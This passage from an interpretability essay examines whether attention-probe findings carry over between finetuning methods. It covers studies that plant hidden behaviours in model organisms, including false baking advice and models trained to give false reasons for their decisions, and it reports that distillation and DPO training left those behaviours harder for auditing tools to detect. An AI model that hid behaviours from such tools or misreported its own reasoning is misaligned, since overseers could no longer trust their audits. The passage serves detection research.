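The comparison of adapter placements is the most relevant one for attention probes. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLPs alone, even when they had about as many parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, MLP-only LoRA at rank 128 (0.24 billion parameters) learned better than attention-only LoRA at rank 256 (0.25 billion). Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones brought no further benefit. The article reports the same pattern for a Qwen3 model with several alternative MLPs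 per layer, and for reinforcement learning on maths problems.

So two adapters can reach about the same loss even though one changes the query and key matrices and the other changes only the MLP weights. In the MLP-only model, attention patterns can change only through the inputs to attention. Thinking Machines measured loss and reward but not attention, so we don't know how much the two models' attention patterns differ.

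On Hou and colleagues' number task, the ranking was reversed, with attention-only finetuning about 5 points ahead. The tasks are very different, and finding the second smallest number in a list depends heavily on moving information between tokens. The training settings may also have contributed. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning, so using a single rate can strongly favour one method over another. Hou and colleagues report a single rate for all their GPT-2 models.

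According to *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide for users of its training library, a correctly configured LoRA matches full finetuning with about 67% of the compute. More people are therefore likely to choose LoRA and to follow the guide's advice to put adapters on the MLPs as well as the attention layers. Results from models with attention-only adapters will then cover fewer of the models in use.

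### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether the training method affects what interpretability tools find. It uses model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some behaviour so that researchers can study it or test tools on it. Tools often do well on such models, but Szablewski and colleagues suspected that the usual way of making them, a short round of supervised finetuning at the end, makes the behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

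They planted three harmless behaviours. One group of models gives false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F. Another leans towards Italian dishes whenever the conversation is about food, and the third brings up submarines in any military context. For each behaviour, they used four kinds of training:

| Training | Data | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Prompts with answers that show the behaviour | After post-training |
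| Synthetic documents | News articles, advertisements and other texts that imply it | After post-training |
| Post-hoc DPO | Pairs of answers, of which only the preferred one shows it | After post-training |
| Integrated DPO | Similar pairs, making up less than 2.5% of a full preference dataset | During post-training |

They ran each of the first three with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes seven methods. The integrated version is meant to resemble how a real model might pick up an odd habit from its ordinary training data. It requires a model with public training data, so the main experiments used OLMo 2 1B, whose developers have released its entire pipeline. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma 3 1B. Three behaviours, seven methods and two base models give 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a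 different order, and five more submarine models learned from other data, for a total of 61.

All 61 models went through full finetuning, so the study varies the objective, the data and the stage of training. Hou and colleagues instead held these fixed and varied the parameters.

### Matching the strength of the behaviour

A model that talks about submarines all the time is easier to find out than one that rarely does. To rule this out as an explanation for their results, Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each model showed its behaviour on 435 relevant prompts, with another language model as the judge. They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the seven versions were about equal. These are the rates for the main OLMo models:

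| Behaviour | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2 | 23.4 to 30.6 |
| Italian food | 3.0 | 9.2 to 14.5 |
| Submarines | 20.7 | 74.9 to 80.5 |

Almost all versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. The exceptions were the OLMo models that had learned the cake facts from documents; these models showed the behaviour slightly less often. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, no model in the main results showed the behaviour in more than 1% of its responses.

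Szablewski and colleagues also checked whether ordinary outputs revealed the planted behaviour. They gave a language model samples from each model, without saying what had been planted, and had it guess. Its guesses were moderately accurate for the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the main comparison excludes these models and their Gemma counterparts.

The models were matched on how often they mention submarines, but they were trained differently. The OLMo model with post-hoc DPO and no unrelated data reached its submarine rate after 368 pairs. The integrated model was trained on about 7,000 submarine pairs among 385,283 examples, at a quarter of the learning rate. Differences between the two could come from the stage of training, the surrounding data or the amount of exposure. Matching the rate also doesn't ensure that both models mention submarines in response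 to the same cues.

### Four tools that read activations

All four tools start from the difference between a finetuned model's activations and those of its reference. For three of them, Szablewski and colleagues ran both models on the same 10,000 texts and computed the average change in the residual stream at a given layer and token position,

$$\delta = \operatorname{mean}\,(h_{\text{finetuned}} - h_{\text{reference}}).$$

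Activation steering adds a multiple of $\delta$ to the finetuned model's residual stream while it responds to unrelated prompts. If $\delta$ contains the planted behaviour, the steered responses may show it, for example by including submarines in a bedtime story. A language model compares the steered and ordinary responses and guesses what was planted. Another model grades the guess from 1 to 5.

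The logit lens multiplies $\delta$ by the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last vector into token scores. A softmax then converts these scores into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the tool's score is the total probability of the relevant tokens among the top 100. The Jacobian lens adds a correction for how representations change between layers.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Here it received differences from 20 unrelated prompts and described what it found. A separate language model then tried to name the behaviour from the descriptions, and the score is the share of correct attempts.

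None of these tools uses attention weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about attention probes. They show whether models that behave the same also give the same results when a tool examines their internals. Researchers assume something similar for most attention probes when they apply a result from one finetuned model to another.

### How far the results varied

The submarine models had the strongest signals on the logit lens. The table gives the scores for OLMo's last two layers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

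| Training | Behaviour rate (%) | Second-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed data | 77.5 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 74.9 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2 | 0.003 | 0.687 |

In the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest score mentions submarines most often. The order is quite different one layer earlier, where the model trained on unmixed demonstrations has the faintest signal instead of the clearest. Someone who tested the logit lens on only one layer of one of these models could reach very different conclusions about how well it works, depending on which layer and model they chose.

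The contrast between the two unmixed rows is especially informative because the models differ mainly in their training objective and the number of examples needed to match the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues built the demonstrations from the prompts and preferred answers in the DPO pairs, so both models learned from the same kind of text and behave almost identically.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest score for activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. The logit lens gave one counterexample, on Italian food.

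The source of the training data mattered too. Szablewski and colleagues trained a second set of submarine models on fully synthetic pairs instead of rewritten pairs from an existing dataset. These models behaved similarly, but the tools found less in them. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests the other results are not just noise. However, the shuffling test used only the cake models, and the tools already found little in most of those, which leaves less room for variation.

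Comparing with a reference model was nearly essential for the logit lens. When the researchers applied it to the finetuned submarine models' activations without subtracting the reference model's, no score in these two layers exceeded 0.00002. They also tried sparse autoencoders on twelve of the Gemma models, but left them out of the main results because only one model rose above the noise on unrelated prompts.

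These are small models with harmless habits, and larger ones may differ. But the experiment gives good evidence against the common shortcut of treating two finetuned models as interchangeable for an interpretability tool because they do the same thing equally often. Park and colleagues' comparison of supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning gave similar evidence, since the two methods added largely different heads to the same base model.

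### Behaviour learned from another model

Distillation reduced the tools' success much further. Szablewski and colleagues used their trained models as teachers, finetuning a clean model on each teacher's responses to relevant prompts. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and Gemma teachers with OLMo students, because students can pick up hidden traits from a teacher that shares their base model. This produced 96 students, including some whose teacher had only received an instruction in its prompt. They excluded one student that wrote incoherent text.

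Activation oracles named the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the students of those models. The teacher's own training mattered a good deal:

| Teacher's training | Oracle accuracy on students (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7 |
| DPO | 5.6 |

The students of post-hoc DPO teachers were even harder to read than the integrated DPO models (6.0% versus 10.8%). The researchers ran the other three tools on only some of the students and reported similar trends.

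Szablewski and colleagues suggest that finetuning data written by another system has an unnatural style, and that tools partly detect this style. A student is trained only on the teacher's responses, where the behaviour appears in the teacher's normal style. This would explain why DPO teachers produce the least readable students, since DPO rewards the difference between two similar answers and not their shared style. They do not test this explanation separately, for instance by rewriting the demonstrations in the model's own style and changing nothing else.

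If it is right, some interpretability tools succeed on finetuned models by detecting that finetuning took place. Attention probes could have the same weakness. A probe might separate a finetuned model from its base because the finetuned model attends differently to an unfamiliar style, and a researcher could mistake this for a sign of the planted behaviour.

### Traces of narrow finetuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the steering method and the idea of reading $\delta$ on unrelated text. Narrow finetuning means training on data about a single topic or behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recount that amplifying the average difference was often enough to reveal what such models had learned. Mixing unrelated data into the training set reliably weakened the effect, even at one unrelated example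 for every ten relevant ones.

A likely reason is that when the data is narrow, such as texts only about cakes, the model can lower its loss by pushing its activations towards cakes on every text. If the data also covers other topics, the same push makes cake words more likely where they don't belong, which raises the loss. Training then favours a push that depends on the topic. Suppose the push has length 10. If the model applies it to every text, $\delta$ also has length 10. If the model applies it only to cake texts, and these make up 2% of the sample, $\delta$ has length 0.2.

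But Szablewski and colleagues found no reliable effect of mixing, although they used equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two cases, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Among the students, it lowered accuracy by 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from demonstrations and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

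Part of the disagreement may arise because models are matched on how often they show a behaviour, and a diluted model usually needs more training to reach the same rate. The OLMo cake model with mixed DPO data was trained on about 6,750 cake pairs, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one, and the additional training could offset the dilution. The unrelated data was also less varied than Szablewski and colleagues had intended, because about 36% of the dataset they used for mixing in most of their models consisted of duplicates.

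A trace in the activations need not show up in the attention patterns. Suppose finetuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at every position and leaves a head's own weights alone. Ignoring normalisation and scaling, the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ becomes

$$(h_t + \delta)^\top M (h_s + \delta) = h_t^\top M h_s + \delta^\top M h_s + h_t^\top M \delta + \delta^\top M \delta.$$

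The last two terms are the same for every $s$, so they cancel in the softmax, as a key bias does. Even a large $\delta$ changes the attention pattern only if $\delta^\top M h_s$ differs between tokens. Neither cancellation is exact in models that rotate queries and keys by position.

An attention probe may therefore miss a trace that an activation tool detects easily. This is a drawback when trying to detect that a model was finetuned, but it can be an advantage when studying how the model solves a task, because a constant push towards cakes explains little about how it does so.

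### Known rules and misleading explanations

There is no precise description of how a model should compute a planted behaviour such as a fondness for submarines. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) instead generated decision rules and trained models to follow them, so they knew exactly which parts of the input should matter.

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each with its own decision rule and 100,000 examples, and kept only the models that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. Each input describes a case with ten fields. In one scenario, the fields are a car's brand, colour, price, fuel economy and so on, and the model decides whether to buy it. A simple rule uses one field, such as buying the car if it does at most 32 miles per gallon, while the most complex rules combine four.

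The models also differed in what they learned to say about their decisions. A third learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third learned to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and a third learned no explanations. By the 95% standard, all three groups followed their rules equally well.

The test was to predict a model's decisions on new cases. One language model received ten cases with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and a second language model applied that rule to the new cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

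| Information besides the ten cases | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

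Gradients measure how strongly the decision responds to small changes in each field's tokens. Relevance patching is similar but modifies the rules for passing the gradient backwards. Both tools helped regardless of what the models had learned to say. The models' own explanations helped most when they were true, but false explanations were worse than having no tool. The remaining tools made little difference or did slightly worse than no tool.

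The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points on either side, so some of the smaller gains are uncertain. The tools helped more with identifying the right fields than with improving the predictions. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6 to 78.4. Exact thresholds, such as 32 miles per gallon, were harder to recover from ten cases.

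Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new case $X$, $D$ the known cases, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. Then

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information, in nats, that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond everything else. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, it can improve predictions by at most 10 percentage points. The limit applies to attention probes as well. If a finetuned model explains itself truthfully, a perfectly valid probe may add nothing to what users can learn by asking.

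To see why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output to score the importance of every field with two possible values in 80 of the car models. For relevance patching, whether the field was in the model's rule explained 55.5% of the variance in scores beyond what the field and its value explained. For the logit lens, it explained only 2.3%, while the identity of the field explained 46.8%. The logit lens gave some fields high scores in every model, whether or not the model used them.

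Attention could have the same bias. If a head in Gemma attends strongly to prices in all texts about cars, a probe on that head would point to the price in every finetuned model, including those whose outputs don't depend on it. Comparing models whose rules use the price with models whose rules don't would reveal this bias. Testing the probe on a randomly initialised model would not, because the bias comes from pretraining.

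Zhong and colleagues also trained some additional models on a mix of one general text example for every four about cars. They hoped this would help the sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had trained on the original model, but it made no significant difference. The gradient tools still had an advantage.

All 720 models in *Pando* were finetuned with a rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices. This allows attention patterns to change in every layer, although the key matrices stay fixed. *Pando* varies only what the models learned, so it does not show how well the tools would work after full finetuning or with adapters on the MLPs.

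The study does include one attempt to use attention weights. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about 25 hours looking for a better way to combine tools on the car models without explanations. Among other things, its 78 experiments tried attention weights, hidden states, probing classifiers and sparse autoencoder features, and all four lowered performance. The best version it found used relevance patching and the models' own continuations, and beat relevance patching alone by only 1 to 2 points.

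This is weak evidence against attention probes. The agent gave attention weights to a language model as text alongside other tools' output, so the weights may have hurt performance simply by making the prompt longer or more confusing. The scores were also noisy. In the agent's quick tests, the same code scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on another. A fairer test would fit an attention probe to some of the 720 models and check whether it picks out the right fields in the rest. Zhong and colleagues have released the models and code, so other researchers could run this test.

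## What does agreement across finetuning methods show?

Hou and colleagues got similar probe scores from three of their four GPT-2 models and treated this as support for a claim about finetuned models they had not tested. Scientists in many fields likewise become more confident in a result when they reach it by different means. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis and disagree about when it works.

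### Agreement between simplified models

Mathematical models of evolution all contain false simplifications, so a result may depend on a simplification and not on the biology. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposes deriving the result from several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, Levins wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that the result is less likely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

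One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats and from another with a continuous range of habitats. In both, he worked out which population would do best without considering genetics, so he added a model with one gene in two variants, which also supported the claim.

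He also gave an example where agreement is misleading. Two different models implied that a high rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. Levins traced both results to a property that nobody had intended, which was that a high rate of increase also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. In the simpler model, adding predators can reverse the result. With population $x$, rate of increase $r$, carrying capacity $K$ and predation rate $p$,

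$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K} - p x,$$

and the population settles at $K(1 - p/r)$ if $r$ is greater than $p$. For $p = 0.1$, that is $0.5K$ when $r = 0.2$ and $0.9K$ when $r = 1$, so faster growth now means a larger population.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to experiments and measurements. If each of $m$ methods fails independently with probability $p_0$, the probability that they all fail is $p_0^m$. For three methods and $p_0 = 0.2$, this probability is 0.008, but it is 0.2 if one shared flaw causes all the failures. Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for cases where researchers wrongly presume that their methods are independent.

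### What a new test has to rule out

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins's models cannot be independent, because he requires them to share an assumption. According to Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, they also criticised the method as a nonempirical form of confirmation. That criticism doesn't apply to finetuned language models, because they are the objects of study and not simplified descriptions of something else, so probing one yields a new observation. The objection about independence still applies, since finetuned versions of one base model have much in common.

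*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, then saw the same motion with other kinds of pollen and with powdered minerals. The experiments had the fluid and much else in common, so a flaw in one would probably have affected the others. But the other pollens ruled out the idea that the unusual shape of the first kind caused the motion, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments as evidence that the motion comes from movements within the fluid.

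On Schupbach's account, a new test is valuable if the favoured explanation makes the observed result very likely and a surviving rival makes it very unlikely. Suppose that, after all earlier tests, the favoured explanation has probability $h$, the rival $h'$ and everything else $c$, and that only one of them can be true. If the new result eliminates the rival, the favoured explanation rises to approximately

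$$\frac{h}{h + c\,u},$$

where $u$ is the probability of the new result under the remaining explanations. With $h = 0.4$, $h' = 0.3$, $c = 0.3$ and $u = 1$, the probability rises from 40% to 57%. If the rival had started at only 0.05 and $c$ at 0.55, it would have risen to 42%. Eliminating a rival that was never plausible adds little.

Dependence still limits what agreement can show. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, which is about theoretical models, argues that agreement can raise confidence in a result without independence, but that reaching high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent.

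### Counting agreements

A Bayesian calculation shows how much dependence matters. Suppose a probe result is at first equally likely to be general across finetuning methods or not. Assume also that each new method has a 0.9 probability of agreeing with the original result if the result is general, and a 0.5 probability if it isn't, because a limited result may still hold for many methods. One agreement then multiplies the odds that the result is general by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$.

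| Agreements | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the result is general |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 64% |
| Three, independent | 5.8 | 85% |
| Three, partly dependent | 2.3 | 69% |
| Three, fully dependent | 1.8 | 64% |

Agreements are independent here if, once we know whether the result is general, seeing one doesn't change the probability of the next. In the fully dependent case, the first agreement guarantees the other two whether or not the result is general, so they add no evidence. The partly dependent row assumes that the second agreement has a probability of 0.95 if the result is general and 0.8 if it isn't, and that the third has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9.

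If the fully finetuned model provides the original result in the GPT-2 comparison, two of the three other models agreed with it (attention-only and MLP-only) and one did not (bias-only). Two independent agreements would multiply the odds by 3.24 and raise the probability to 76%. A disagreement multiplies the odds by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so counting it at full weight lowers the combined multiplier to 0.65 and the probability to 39%. With these numbers, whether the comparison supports the general claim depends on how one treats the bias-only model.

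### What the GPT-2 models had in common

All four models shared their pretrained weights, task, training objective, kind of training data and probe. Hou and colleagues used random seed 42 for all their reported experiments, so the models may have seen the same lists in the same order.

These shared features determine which explanations of the high scores the agreement can eliminate:

| Possible explanation of the fully finetuned model's scores | After the comparison |
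|---|---|
| High scores require updated query and key matrices | Ruled out by the MLP-only model |
| High scores require updated MLPs | Ruled out by the attention-only model |
| High scores require updated token embeddings | Ruled out by both |
| GPT-2's pretraining makes this attention pattern easy to learn | Still possible |
| The pattern results from supervised training on a one-token answer | Still possible |
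| The pattern is specific to this task | Still possible |
| The probe responds to something other than the assumed procedure | Still possible |
| The partially finetuned models have the pattern but don't use it | Still possible, since they had no pruning test |

Some of the remaining explanations are quite plausible. In one of its upper layers, pretrained GPT-2 already gave slightly more attention to the largest number, so finetuning may have built on a tendency that another base model would lack. The training objective could matter too. Szablewski and colleagues found that activation tools gave very different results for models that behaved almost identically but had learned the behaviour from different kinds of training. That is only indirect evidence about attention, but it makes agreement between supervised and reinforcement-trained models much more informative than another agreement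 between supervised ones.

A fault in the shared probe would affect all four results. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments such as Brown's but argues that it often fails for theoretical models. She points out that the reading on a scale is explained by both the person's weight and the fact that the scale works. Likewise, high probe scores support the reasoning tree only if the probe detects what it should, and running it on more finetuned models doesn't test whether it does.

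### The best case for the original inference

Despite these limits, the comparison was a reasonable check for Hou and colleagues' study. For their main results, they updated all the parameters in GPT-2 but only the attention parameters in LLaMA. This difference might affect the probe, and comparing full and attention-only finetuning on GPT-2 tests for that. The two GPT-2 models had almost the same accuracy, so a difference in task performance could not have obscured the result. The choice of which parameters to update could still matter in LLaMA, even if it doesn't in GPT-2.

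The claim could plausibly have failed on the MLP-only model, because the probe reads attention and high scores might have appeared only in models whose attention parameters had changed. The MLP-only model got similar scores even though its attention parameters stayed fixed. On Schupbach's account, this is the most valuable agreement in the comparison because it eliminates the strongest rival explanation.

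The shared pretrained weights did not guarantee agreement either. Both probe scores were low before finetuning, so the attention-only and MLP-only models must each have developed most of the pattern during their own training.

The evidence is therefore fairly good that, in GPT-2 on this task, high probe scores do not depend on whether supervised finetuning updates the attention parameters, the MLPs or all parameters. Extending this claim to LoRA on the same matrices is a moderate extrapolation. Extending it to other base models, tasks or training objectives is a much larger one, because the comparison did not vary any of them.

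### The model that disagreed

Wimsatt lists explaining failures of agreement as a basic step of robustness analysis, and *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) also discusses the value of finding that a result is not robust. Schupbach mentions the bacterial mesosome, a structure that biologists saw in early electron micrographs. It appeared only when biologists prepared the sample in certain ways, which showed that the preparation had created it. If several laboratories had used the same preparation, their agreement would have hidden the error.

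If Hou and colleagues are right that the bias-only model disagreed because it had learned the task poorly, leaving it out is reasonable as long as the claim covers only models that learned the task well. A model that gets almost a quarter of its lists wrong may not have a consistent procedure for the probe to find. Leaving it out of the Bayesian calculation means assuming that a poorly trained model is equally likely to disagree whether or not the result is general, so the disagreement multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 0.2.

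The comparison cannot test this assumption. The only bias-only model is also the only one with low accuracy, so finetuning method and accuracy are confounded. The method is also a plausible explanation, because bias-only finetuning limits how attention can change.

Hou and colleagues' condition that performance not drop significantly is also vague because they don't say how large a drop counts as significant. Any cutoff between the MLP-only model's accuracy of 94% and the bias-only model's 77% fits their results. Without a cutoff chosen in advance, a researcher could dismiss almost any future disagreement by pointing to a somewhat lower accuracy.

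Fully finetuning a model but stopping training at about 77% accuracy would separate the two explanations, because this model would match the bias-only model's accuracy and use the original finetuning method.

| Scores of the stopped model | Likely explanation of the bias-only result |
|---|---|
| Similar to the bias-only model's | Low accuracy is enough to explain it |
| Similar to the original fully finetuned model's | Bias-only finetuning affects the scores in some other way |
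| In between | Both may contribute |

This test is imperfect because a model stopped early is still learning, while the bias-only model may have reached its limit, so the two could make different kinds of error at the same accuracy. Saving the fully finetuned model at several accuracies, such as 60%, 70%, 77%, 85% and 95%, and plotting the probe scores against accuracy would be more informative. If accuracy explains the scores, the MLP-only and bias-only models should both lie close to that curve.

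Without further training, researchers could also probe the bias-only and fully finetuned models only on lists that both answer correctly, which would leave about three quarters of the test set. If the difference in scores disappeared, errors would be the likely cause. If it remained, low accuracy alone would be a less convincing explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because the bias-only model may get some answers right by luck.

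### When similar scores count as equal

Even for the models that agreed, "roughly the same" is a weaker finding than it may seem, partly because scores near the maximum have little room to differ. The fully finetuned model's height classifier had a raw F1 of 99.47, so no other model could score more than about half a point higher.

A ceiling on probe scores can also hide differences in the attention itself. Suppose the answer is the second smallest number in a list and, in an upper layer, one model puts 0.60 of its attention on the answer and 0.20 on the smallest number, while another puts 0.35 and 0.30 on them. If these weights hardly vary from list to list, a classifier refitted to each model can separate the two numbers almost perfectly, so both models get about the same score. Yet the difference between the two weights is eight times as large in the first model (0.40 compared with 0.05).

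Random variation between training runs is another reason. Hou and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary, so suppose that scores from repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between single runs of two methods then has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ points. Single runs could therefore give nearly identical scores for methods whose true averages differ by 5 points, or scores 5 points apart for methods with the same true average.

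Failing to find a significant difference between finetuning methods doesn't show that they are equivalent, because a small enough experiment will rarely find one. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, which is called the equivalence margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference and conclude that the methods are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The usual choice is a 90% interval, which corresponds to testing each end of the margin at the 5% level.

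Here is how that would work with a margin of 5 points either way, an observed difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3:

| Runs per method | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.2 to 7.2 | No | Not shown |
| 10 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No | Yes |
| 50 | 1.0 to 3.0 | Yes | Yes |

Three runs are too few to establish either a difference or equivalence. With 50 runs, the experiment establishes that the difference is real but too small to matter, which counts as equivalence.

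The right margin depends on how the probe is used. Full finetuning raised GPT-2's usefulness score by about 88 points, so a margin of 10 would be enough to tell models that have the pattern from models that don't. It would be far too wide for Hou and colleagues' comparison of the two versions of LLaMA, where they interpreted differences of only 3 to 13 points on depth-1 problems. Researchers have to fix the margin before seeing the scores, because otherwise they can always choose one just wide enough for the scores to agree.

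### Refitted probes and different heads

Suppose the scores really were equal. That would still be evidence about refitted probes only. Refitting can hide a change that would make a frozen probe useless. Imagine a usefulness classifier that sees the average attention to each number in two layers. The finetuned models A and B both single out the two useful numbers, but in different layers:

| Model | Useful numbers (layer 1, layer 2) | Other numbers (layer 1, layer 2) |
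|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.06 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| B | 0.06, 0.30 | 0.06, 0.03 |

A nearest-neighbour classifier refitted to each model separates the two groups perfectly. But if we freeze the classifier from A and use it on B, it labels every number useless, because the useful numbers in B are 0.34 from A's useful numbers and only 0.24 from A's useless numbers. Its macro F1 would be slightly below GPT-2's random-model baseline.

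Such a shift between layers seems unlikely for the fully finetuned and attention-only models, because their plots of average attention by layer looked very similar. Those plots suggest more strongly than the scores do that a frozen MechanisticProbe would transfer between the two models. Testing this directly would be easy, since it requires only the attention weights Hou and colleagues had already collected.

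However, the plots average over heads, as MechanisticProbe does, so they cannot show whether the same heads produced the pattern in each model. Anyone using the result to choose heads to monitor or edit would need to know this. To find out, researchers would have to take the heads they found in one GPT-2 model, prune those heads from each of the others, and see whether accuracy falls by a similar amount.

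## How can a claim about untested finetuned models be supported?

Hou and colleagues conclude that MechanisticProbe can be used generally, but they don't specify what should stay the same in an untested finetuned model. The probe might give similar scores, the model might use the same heads, or it might follow the same procedure with different heads. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

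### What should stay the same

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it means for two models to have the same circuit and proposes five axes along which they can correspond. The table applies each axis to one attention finding, the size-sensitive heads in GPT-2 finetuned on the number task.

| Axis | What the models share | Example of a claim |
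|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Every finetuned GPT-2 that solves the task has size-sensitive heads and loses accuracy without them |
| Developmental | When the components appear in training | The heads appear after about the same number of finetuning steps |
| Positional | Where the components are | The heads are in the same layers, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | How the components connect to others | Heads that attend to the answer read from earlier heads that attend to the k smallest numbers |
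| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | Finetuning changes the heads' query and key matrices in similar directions |

Two models can agree on one axis and differ on another. The MLP-only GPT-2 cannot match the fully finetuned model on the last claim because its query and key matrices never changed, but its heads may still perform the same function. On the positional axis, finetuned versions of one base model have an advantage over models trained from scratch because heads with the same number started out identical.

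Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token. The study used Pythia, a family of small open models from EleutherAI, in four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each. For every head, Trott averaged the attention from each token to the one before it,

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1},$$

on sentences from ten English stories, and repeated this at 16 points in pretraining. In all four sizes, the strongest such heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Someone who had studied a single seed could have predicted when these heads would appear in the others, but not reliably where.

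The score $R_h$ is an attention probe that needs no fitting, and Trott acknowledges that it doesn't show what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore doesn't test the functional axis, even for this simple kind of head.

A claim also has to be at the right level of detail. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that researchers should describe mechanisms at a level that stays stable when someone retrains the model, and that a claim about neuron 347 in layer 8 is usually too specific. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that different attention heads may take over a job during training while the overall algorithm remains. This is a reason to make claims about the functions that heads perform rather than about particular heads. But a frozen probe that reads particular heads depends on those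 heads keeping the same functions.

One objection to Trott's scheme is that only function matters. Trott agrees that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, but argues that it is more credible that two circuits are the same if they also match on the other axes. A companion essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives an example of functional sameness: knocking out each circuit changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.

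Another objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in any new model, so nobody will need to generalise from old models. Trott replies that researchers would still need terms for comparing what the tools find. The objection is stronger for someone who only wants to know whether a probe works on one model, because a direct test, if it is easy to run, is better than an argument from other models.

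Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose comparing two models without describing what either one does. They create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. Then they check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, each outcome should occur about half the time. In each of $n$ rounds they make this comparison once for each model, and if the model's own variant is closer $s$ times in total, the score is

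$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

With 10 rounds and 15 cases in which the variant is closer, the score is 0.5.

The method was tested on transformers with hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count. Pairs of sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. This result is promising for the number task, where MechanisticProbe tests for one assumed procedure and could miss a model that counts instead.

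The method has drawbacks. It uses activations rather than attention, and researchers must find each model's circuit before they can make the variants. The result also depends on how much the variants differ from the original model. If the differences are tiny, a model will always be closest to its own variant, so even two models with the same algorithm will get a low score. Sun and Toneva compared different pretrained models, so it's unclear how well the method would work on finetuned versions of one base model.

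### Four claims and the tests they need

The table lists four claims in order of how much they commit a researcher to.

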